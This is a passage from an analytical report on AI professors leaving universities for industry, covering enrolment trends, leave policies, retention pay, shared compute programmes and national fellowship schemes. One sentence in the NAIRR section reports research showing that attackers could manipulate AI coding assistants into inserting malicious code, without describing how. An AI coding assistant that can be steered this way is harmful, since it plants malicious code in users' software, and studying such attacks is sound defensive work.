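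The Computing Research Association expects the fall in new students to reduce the number of doctorates awarded in the early 2030s, and with it the supply of postdocs and faculty candidates. If students entering in 2025 take six years to graduate and then spend two as postdocs, departments will notice the shortage of faculty candidates in about 2033.

#### Do departures open posts for younger scholars?

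When a professor resigns to join a company, a younger scholar could fill the post, but few posts open this way. Of the 267 faculty losses that departments reported to the CRA in 2025, 105 were retirements, 101 were moves to other academic jobs and only 20 were moves to non-academic jobs. Departments filled 303 assistant professor posts that year, so even if a new assistant professor had replaced each of those 20, these hires would have been less than 7% of the total. Professors who take leave do not free a permanent post.

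Departments' own plans to expand matter much more. Departments hope to grow by 170 assistant professors within a year, over eight times the number of people they lost to industry, though some searches will probably fail.

#### Are there enough candidates?

There seem to be enough candidates to fill the faculty openings. Of the new assistant professors whose previous position is known, 38% had recently been postdocs, 34% came from other universities and 17% had just finished a doctorate. If the same proportions hold for all 303 posts, about 200 went to people who were not already at another university. More than 500 people with new computing doctorates entered academia in 2025, over twice the number of those 200 posts, though not all of them want to be professors or would be good at it. Many became postdocs and will look for a permanent post later.

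Of 98 failed searches, 45 failed because candidates rejected offers, and only 21 because no one met the department's goals. Universities can find people they want to hire, but often lose them to another employer.

Competition for the best candidates could still lower the quality of supervision, since a department may fill every post with its third choice. Waldinger's results from 1930s Germany suggest that the quality of a department matters a great deal to its doctoral students, so the number of filled posts is a poor measure of what they have lost.

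The outlook is mixed for doctoral students who want to become professors. Some rivals have chosen industry, departments plan to grow, and candidates with a company offer can negotiate. But very few AI graduates go straight into a tenure-track post, and spending two or more years as a postdoc means giving up a company salary several times as high.

### What else changed in 2025 and 2026

The professors who left for AI companies in 2026 cannot have caused the fall in new doctoral students in autumn 2025. Earlier departures could have contributed, but only a little. An adviser with six students on a six-year programme takes on about one a year, so the 20 people who left for non-academic jobs would mean about 20 fewer new students, out of a fall of 437. Even if another 60 were on leave at companies and had stopped taking students, departures would account for less than a fifth of the fall. The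 share could be much larger at a department that has lost several AI professors.

#### Research funding

Cuts to federal research money are a more plausible cause, because grants pay for so many doctoral students. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the US government ended or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, affecting about 3,800 projects. The budget proposed for 2026 would have cut the National Science Foundation by 55%. In 2016, Boules and colleagues wrote that one of the foundation's divisions funded 87% of computing research.

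Azoulay and colleagues surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. These were intentions stated at an alarming moment, and many respondents may have stayed. Biomedical researchers also depend on a different agency from most computer scientists. But the survey shows that young scientists can turn away from academic careers in large numbers for reasons unrelated to AI companies hiring their professors.

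#### Visas

Visa rules matter because most computing doctoral students in the United States come from abroad. At least 64% of new computer science students in 2025 were nonresidents. The Computing Research Association names visa and immigration problems as one likely reason for falling enrolment. Stanford HAI expects fewer foreign graduates because the government has revoked student visas and discouraged applicants.

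The admissions figures only weakly support the idea that visas are the main cause. Departments made 4,245 offers to international applicants and 1,710 to domestic ones. The number of new nonresident students equaled about 47% of the international offers, and the number of new resident students equaled about 53% of the domestic offers. The gap would probably be wider if visas had stopped a large share of accepted students from coming. But international students may always have been more likely to accept offers, in which case even a small gap now would mean a real loss. Departments that expected visa trouble may also have made fewer international offers.

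#### AI systems that do research work

AI now does some of the work that used to teach doctoral students how to do research, such as writing code, running routine experiments and drafting papers. Chandar and Frazier cite an OpenAI estimate that its agents do 3.1 days' worth of work for every day of human labour. A professor with similar tools might need fewer research assistants, or might start more projects and want more of them. The enrolment figures don't show which is happening.

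The evidence on how students themselves use AI is better. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) studied dissertations from nearly all recent US graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a service that detects AI-generated text, and looked up what the graduates did next. The study covered more than 226,000 people, according to *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026). The share of abstracts with AI writing rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. Mathematics and computer science had the highest rate, 36%.

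Among graduates who had done their first degree in the United States, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to enter academia and 16% more likely to enter industry. Gross and colleagues compared people from the same programme and year, so differences between universities do not explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell what does. Gross fears that relying on AI may have left some students less prepared for research, but also suggests that students who already planned to leave academia saw less reason to polish a dissertation no employer would read. An abstract is also only about a page of a document that may run to 200, so it is weak evidence of who did the research.

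Isola argues that AI has not made doctoral training less useful, because people will still need to understand what AI produces, and learning a subject deeply will take about as long as it always has. If Isola is wrong, students might reasonably leave early or never apply, whatever their professors do. Applications have risen, though, which suggests that many prospective students agree with Isola, or at least see a doctorate as a good way into an AI company.

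## What have universities and governments tried, and has it worked?

Universities and governments have tried to keep AI professors, give them more computing power, protect their students and train successors. They usually publish how much they spent and how many people took part, but hardly ever whether more professors stayed or students did better. The spending figures are still useful for judging whether a scheme is large enough to compete with a company's offer.

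### Paying professors to stay

To match what the top 1% earn in industry, a university would have to pay each such professor about $1.5 million more a year. At the threshold of the top 10%, the gap is about $331,000 (both figures are in 2015 dollars). The Becker Friedman Institute, a University of Chicago centre that summarised Akcigit and colleagues' study, warns that pay pressure strains university budgets, which rely on grants and on teaching income that subsidises other work.

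Universities have traditionally paid a professor more through an *endowed chair*. A donor gives a lump sum, the university invests it, and the chair's holder gets the yearly payout as salary or research money. At a payout of 4.5%, a chair would need an endowment of about $7.4 million to close the $331,000 gap and $34 million to close the larger one. A gift of $500 million, which very few universities ever receive, would close the larger gap for about 14 professors.

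Most endowed chairs are far smaller. In 2012 Amazon gave the University of Washington $2 million for two professorships in machine learning, which went to Carlos Guestrin and Emily Fox. By 2018 both were working for Apple, and both later became professors at Stanford. One case proves little, but a $1 million endowment yields $45,000 a year at 4.5%, which a technology company can easily beat.

Raising everybody's pay is an expensive way to prevent departures. Suppose the hypothetical department of 20 AI professors gives each of them $100,000 more a year, and this halves the departure rate from 3.4% to 1.7%. The department spends $2 million a year to prevent one departure every three years, or nearly $6 million for each departure prevented. If the rate before the raise is the lower 1.1%, and it also halves, the cost is about $18 million.

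Universities therefore tend to save large raises for people with an outside offer. This is much cheaper than giving everyone a large raise, but it encourages other professors to seek offers, and one who interviews at a lab only to win a raise may end up wanting to work there. It also widens pay gaps between colleagues who do the same teaching.

Reducing professors' teaching loads costs less money, but students get fewer courses from them. If each of the 20 professors taught one course a year instead of two, the department would need someone else to teach 20 courses, which is more than three full-time lecturers' work. The reduction might be worthwhile for a professor who would otherwise leave six doctoral students without a supervisor, but offering it to all professors would recreate much of the teaching gap it was meant to prevent.

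### What the leave rules allow

Leave costs the university very little in cash, which may be why almost every university offers it. The written rules are fairly similar on length but differ a great deal on what the professor still owes to students:

| University and type of leave | Normal length | Maximum | Duties to doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, entrepreneurial leave | One year | No fixed limit | Agree arrangements with the dean or chair |
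| MIT, professional leave | One academic year | Two years, or more in extraordinary cases | None stated |
| Carnegie Mellon, leave with outside funding | One year | Two years, except for some government posts | None stated |
| Columbia, School of International and Public Affairs | One year at a time | Normally two consecutive years | Keep supervising theses and attend examinations |

The University of Chicago requires less of professors who join companies than of those on other kinds of leave. On research leave, they must advise graduate students as usual. On leave to a government agency, they must do the same or find a suitable alternative. On entrepreneurial leave, which covers established companies as well as startups, they only have to make "suitable arrangements" with the dean or chair. A chair could insist on a weekly meeting or a co-adviser, or could accept a promise to answer emails.

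MIT's *7.5 Leaves of Absence and Faculty Teaching Relief* requires professors released from teaching to care for a newborn to keep advising theses, but sets no such duty for professors on unpaid professional leave. When approving unpaid leave, the department head may well ask the professor to keep advising, but students cannot cite a rule that requires it.

The clearest requirement is in Columbia SIPA's *Full-Time Faculty Leave Procedures*, which make professors on leave responsible for guiding their thesis students and expect them at qualifying examinations and thesis defences, by video if necessary. Only protected medical leave is exempt. The school teaches international affairs and trains few computer scientists, so its rule is mainly useful as a model. The rule also works only if absent advisers can guide students properly, and those with demanding company jobs and confidentiality agreements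 may not be able to.

Carnegie Mellon does the most to protect courses. Under its *Faculty Leaves* (1973), professors should apply by 15 December for leave in the following academic year, and the university may reject a later request if it cannot find a replacement. That gives a department about eight months to cover a course. The university encourages leave for service to corporations, but normally no more than once every four years.

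Carnegie Mellon also requires professors who take university-paid leave to return for at least a year or repay the money. The rule would do more for retention if it also covered company-paid leave, at the end of which professors can resign without owing the university anything.

Other universities make the end of the leave the deadline for returning. According to the Harvard Chan School, Harvard's school of public health, university policy allows one year of leave and one renewal, and a professor who doesn't return by the end of the leave loses the appointment. Harvard's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024) recommend a signed memorandum setting out the professor's role during the absence. Such a memorandum could name the co-adviser and specify how quickly the professor must read drafts and who runs the grants. Students would benefit most if they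 received a copy.

A stricter approach is to refuse leave. One college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison normally denies it to anyone who has already accepted an outside offer, including one from industry (*Leave of Absence Policy*, 2014). This frees the post immediately, and students can look for a new adviser without waiting two years to learn that they need one, but the college also loses the people who would have come back.

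Stanford limits faculty to two years of leave in seven but makes an exception for government service, which allowed Condoleezza Rice, a former provost, to stay away longer as Secretary of State. The News International reported that when Sarah Soule, the business school's dean, said she worried about losing faculty to AI labs, the school's head of communications, Kristin Harlan, disputed that such leaves are harmful and said ties to industry complement the school's mission. Whether the leaves do harm may depend on which professors return.

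Universities know which of their professors returned from company leave, but they do not seem to publish the figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether leave keeps professors at the university or only delays their resignations.

### The case against competing for stars

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier think universities should not try to match the salaries companies offer star researchers. In their *Nature* essay, which Schneier republished as *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, they argue that teams produce the most important science and that companies are wrong to pay so much for supposed lone geniuses. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations consistently had more impact, even after allowing for self-citation. They also point to institutions such as the LIGO collaboration, which first detected gravitational waves and will outlast any of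 its members.

They argue that universities should instead raise doctoral stipends and postdoc salaries, and limit the growth of pay for well-known professors. In the hypothetical department, an extra $10,000 a year for each of the 120 doctoral students would cost $1.2 million, less than the cost of matching one top industry salary. It would also raise the median nine-month stipend for research assistants by more than a third. It would not keep a student with a very large company offer, but most students don't have one.

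Sanders and Schneier also want universities to build AI as a public good. Their example is Apertus, a large language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its makers released the model, code, training data and development process. They aimed to build a model that industry and public administration could trust, rather than to compete with frontier labs. Such a project gives professors and students large-scale work that they can publish in full. It also needs a national supercomputer, and Sanders and Schneier give no evidence that Apertus has kept anyone in Switzerland who would otherwise have left.

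Finally, they want universities to offer more intellectual and civic rewards. They say tenure committees should give credit for maintaining open-source software, advising governments and helping non-profits, and universities should defend researchers against political and corporate interference. Soule similarly points to the freedom to pursue long projects without pressure for quick commercial results.

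The best evidence that researchers value such freedom is a finding, cited in the essay, that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than jobs that forbid it. But the pay gap between industry and universities is much larger than that. Taking 20% off the 2021 industry threshold for the top 10% leaves about $414,000, still more than twice the equivalent figure at universities. The freedom to publish might keep a professor who cares mainly about publishing, but it might not be enough for one who is also worried about housing costs.

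The argument about teams also fails to show that a doctoral student can easily replace a particular adviser, even if large teams produce better papers. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that Cristiano Ronaldo is very well paid although football is a team sport, because a great player makes the rest of the team better. Research on students also suggests that individuals matter. Waldinger found that losing highly cited supervisors did the most harm, and Gofman and Jin found the drop in student founders almost entirely at top departments.

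It is therefore sometimes reasonable to pay more. A raise of $150,000 a year for three years costs $450,000. If it keeps an adviser long enough for most of six students to finish, it might cost less than recruiting a successor, who will want equipment and start-up money. The search for a successor also has roughly a one in four chance of failing. Sharing the professor with a company can cost the university even less, as Ed Lazowska argued at the University of Washington, provided the professor would otherwise have resigned.

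Sanders and Schneier are right that universities should avoid bidding wars, which they would lose anyway. They are less persuasive if they mean that a university should never make a counter-offer. That decision should depend on how many students rely on the professor and how far those students are from graduating, neither of which can be judged well from the professor's fame.

### Giving universities more computing power

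Universities have better prospects of narrowing the gap in compute than the gap in pay, because many researchers can share a machine. The main American schemes operate at three levels:

| Scheme | Level | Known size | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner Institute cluster | One university | 1,144 processors | Size of the cluster, students funded |
| Empire AI | New York State | Over $500 million | More than 130 projects and 500 researchers |
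| National AI Research Resource | United States | $35 million for five years of operations, plus donated and federal computing | Over 800 projects and thousands of users |

#### Harvard's Kempner Institute

In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged $500 million for the Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence. In 2023 the institute ordered almost 400 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. According to The Harvard Crimson, the chips cost about $30,000 each, or roughly $12 million in all. A few months later, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000 of the same chips, about 900 times as many.

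The Kempner Institute has since announced an expansion to 1,144 GPUs, which was due to be fully online in spring 2026. By a rough estimate, the cluster's 808 fastest chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about six weeks to train a model the size of Marin 32B on six trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Nobody else at Harvard could use those chips during that time. So the institute can now train a respectable model occasionally, but it can't let every doctoral student train one.

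Elise Porter, the institute's executive director, looks for important questions that researchers can answer with tens or hundreds of GPUs, rather than trying to compete with companies on size. One such question is how a model's behaviour changes as it grows. Companies also need small experiments like these before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a large one.

Yaron Singer and Boaz Barak left Harvard for companies despite the Zuckerberg money, but their departures are weak evidence of whether the cluster helps keep professors. Singer left in July 2023, before the large order of GPUs arrived, and Barak went on leave in spring 2024, when half of them had yet to arrive. A better test would be whether fewer professors leave now that the cluster is much larger.

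#### New York's Empire AI

Empire AI is a consortium of ten New York institutions, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems. According to the University at Buffalo (2025), the consortium has more than $500 million in public and private backing, of which the state is to provide up to $340 million for construction and equipment.

Empire AI's second system, Beta, cost $40 million and came fully online in August 2026. UBNow (2026), the University at Buffalo's news service, reports that it has 11 times the training capacity of the first system, which dates from 2024. *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), from the governor's office, describes it as the country's most powerful academic research computer and the model for a federal programme of regional hubs.

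HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) counted more than 500 researchers on over 130 projects. Divided equally among 500 researchers, the $40 million machine comes to $80,000 each, or between two and three GPUs at Harvard's 2023 price. Sharing the machine is much more useful than giving each researcher two or three GPUs, because a group that waits its turn can use hundreds at once. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, by Sanders and Schneier's count, so Empire AI's entire backing equals about half a day of their spending.

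#### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to government supercomputers, company cloud services, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to end two years later, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the agency's research infrastructure.

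The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) has won $35 million over five years to run the resource's operations centre with a centre in Texas. The money is for coordination, training and user support, not for buying chips. The resource also lacks a permanent basis in law. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to provide one, according to MeriTalk.

Some of the projects are the kind of work that universities could lose to companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette who showed that attackers could subtly manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. A Cornell team built a simulated environment to test whether AI can tie and untie knots, and found that it struggles with complicated ones. Neither project required a frontier lab's budget, and a company would have had less reason to publish the work on coding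 assistants.

The programme reached more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in its first two years, and NSF now counts over 800 projects. These figures are a good sign of demand, but they do not show who benefited most. OpenMined's *Two Years In*, an account by a non-profit partner, notes that poorly resourced institutions make up only a fraction of users, and that listing resources on a website is not enough because researchers need hands-on help. A department that has just lost its AI professor may have nobody left who knows how to apply.

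When NSF (2025) planned its evaluation of the pilot, it chose between two questions, one about lessons for a full-scale programme and one about early breakthroughs. It meant to examine only one topic area, such as health or trustworthy AI. Neither question was about retention, so the evaluation will not show whether professors with free computing time are less likely to join a company such as OpenAI.

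#### Help from the companies that hire

Much of this help comes from the companies that recruit professors. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in the national resource, and Meta's founder paid for the Kempner Institute. Stanford's business school can use Anthropic's Claude through an agreement the university made in summer 2026, shortly before Chad Jones's year away at the company. Soule said the agreement doesn't meet researchers' needs and that their AI costs keep rising.

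Companies can withdraw this help, or change what it covers, in the middle of a doctorate. A student who tests a company's models with free credits from that company also has an obvious reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't tell researchers what to find. Public machines reduce this dependence, though they still run mostly on Nvidia's chips.

Compute schemes probably do more to help the students who remain than to keep professors. A student with 50 GPUs can finish a project that was impossible with five, but a frontier lab can still offer the student's adviser far more computing power.

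### Protecting the students who stay

Rules and funds for students are much cheaper than star salaries or supercomputers, and they work even if the professor leaves anyway.

The simplest measure is a compulsory co-adviser. Departments could extend Washington's rule for students on company research to every student whose adviser goes on leave, starting on the day the leave begins. This would take some of a colleague's time but no new money. The department would also find out early if no colleague knows the subject, while a second-year student can still change topic.

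Research funders could require mentoring plans to name the person who takes over if the professor leaves. Since 2009, Congress has required applicants seeking grant money for postdocs to include a mentoring plan, and NSF has extended the requirement to doctoral students. NSF intended to study in 2026 which mentoring activities are related to students' career intentions, and naming a replacement would have fit into that study.

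*Bridge funding* pays students for a limited time after a grant ends or leaves with the professor. If the three absences in the hypothetical department left six students without grant money, supporting them at the median stipend for a nine-month academic year would cost about $164,000, plus tuition and insurance. The department could cover much of this with the salaries it no longer pays the absent professors, although it also needs some of that money for substitute teachers.

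A more thorough solution is to fund students directly from the start. The first 22 graduate fellows at Harvard's Kempner Institute received four years of tuition, a stipend and health insurance, along with computing time. Students funded this way can change advisers without losing their pay, and the new adviser doesn't have to find a grant for them. Harvard does not seem to have reported whether its fellows finish faster or change advisers more easily than its other doctoral students, though this would be simple to check.

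To staff courses, universities have mainly hired teaching-track lecturers. This is the only response with good national data. CSET's figures show that it added many teachers, but not enough to keep up with enrolment. It does little for students who have lost an adviser.

Courses taught by company staff, such as Stanford's CS 153, are popular but have the same limitation. They also depend on employers, who may want their engineers back before the course ends.

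### National chairs and fellowships

National schemes try to increase the supply of AI professors, usually by giving selected researchers several years of money:

| Scheme | Announced funding | Typical award |
|---|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Part of a C$125 million strategy in 2017 and a renewal of up to C$443.8 million in 2021 | Several years of research money, renewable |
| UK Turing AI Fellowships | About £46 million | Up to five years |
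| Germany's Humboldt Professorships for AI | Up to €5 million for each professor | Five years, followed by a permanent post |

#### Canada

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the chairs, and more than 100 researchers have held one. Each chair belongs to one of three institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The 2021 renewal set aside about C$162 million over ten years to attract and keep academics, so the programme should continue into the early 2030s. If all of that went to 100 chairs, each would get about C$162,000 a year, which would pay for several doctoral students but would not match an industry salary.

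Professors can hold the chairs while working for companies. Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University both held chairs while leading laboratories in Montreal, Pineau for Facebook and Precup for DeepMind. Allowing this may have kept them at McGill, but it also means that the number of chairs overstates the number of full-time advisers.

Toronto's Vector Institute opened in 2017 with money from the federal and Ontario governments and more than 30 companies. Geoffrey Hinton became its chief scientific adviser. Within two months Uber had hired one of the institute's founders, Raquel Urtasun, to lead a self-driving car laboratory in Toronto. But Urtasun kept a part-time university post, and the laboratory gave local graduates another place to work.

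Vector may have done more to increase the supply of students than to keep professors at universities. It offers scholarships of C$17,500 to people starting AI-related master's degrees in Ontario. Many of them presumably go straight to companies. That serves the province's aim of attracting AI employers but produces few new doctoral advisers.

#### The United Kingdom

The Turing AI Fellowships support researchers at different career stages. In 2020, 15 mid-career researchers shared £20 million, or about £1.3 million each over five years. Those awards should have ended around the end of 2025, the year the government announced Turing AI Global Fellowships for leading researchers willing to move to Britain.

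A five-year award covers most of a doctorate, so a student who joins at the start has a good chance of keeping the same adviser, but one who joins in the award's third year does not. The end of an award is also a natural time for a company to offer the professor a job.

Britain has started to address compute as well. Its own AI Research Resource began accepting proposals in July 2025, according to OpenMined.

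#### Germany

Germany planned up to 30 additional Humboldt Professorships in AI between 2020 and 2024 for researchers working abroad. Experimental scientists can get €5 million over five years, and theoretical scientists can get €3.5 million. The university has to offer a permanent post afterwards, so this is the scheme most likely to leave students with an adviser when the award funding ends.

It also shows the limits of national recruitment. Daniel Rueckert, one of the first holders, moved to Munich from Imperial College London, which gave students in Germany a new adviser but left students in Britain with much less of his time. If every country runs such a scheme, professors will be paid more and move more often, but the total number of advisers will barely change.

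Training more doctoral students and creating university posts for them would increase the number of AI academics, but this takes most of a decade. Governments usually announce new professorships before those students have been trained.

None of the three countries seems to have compared its award holders with similar researchers who narrowly missed an award. That comparison would show how many holders would have stayed at universities without the money. Counting the holders who remain would not be enough. The committees chose researchers with excellent records, whom companies also want, but some of these researchers applied because they had already decided to stay in academia.
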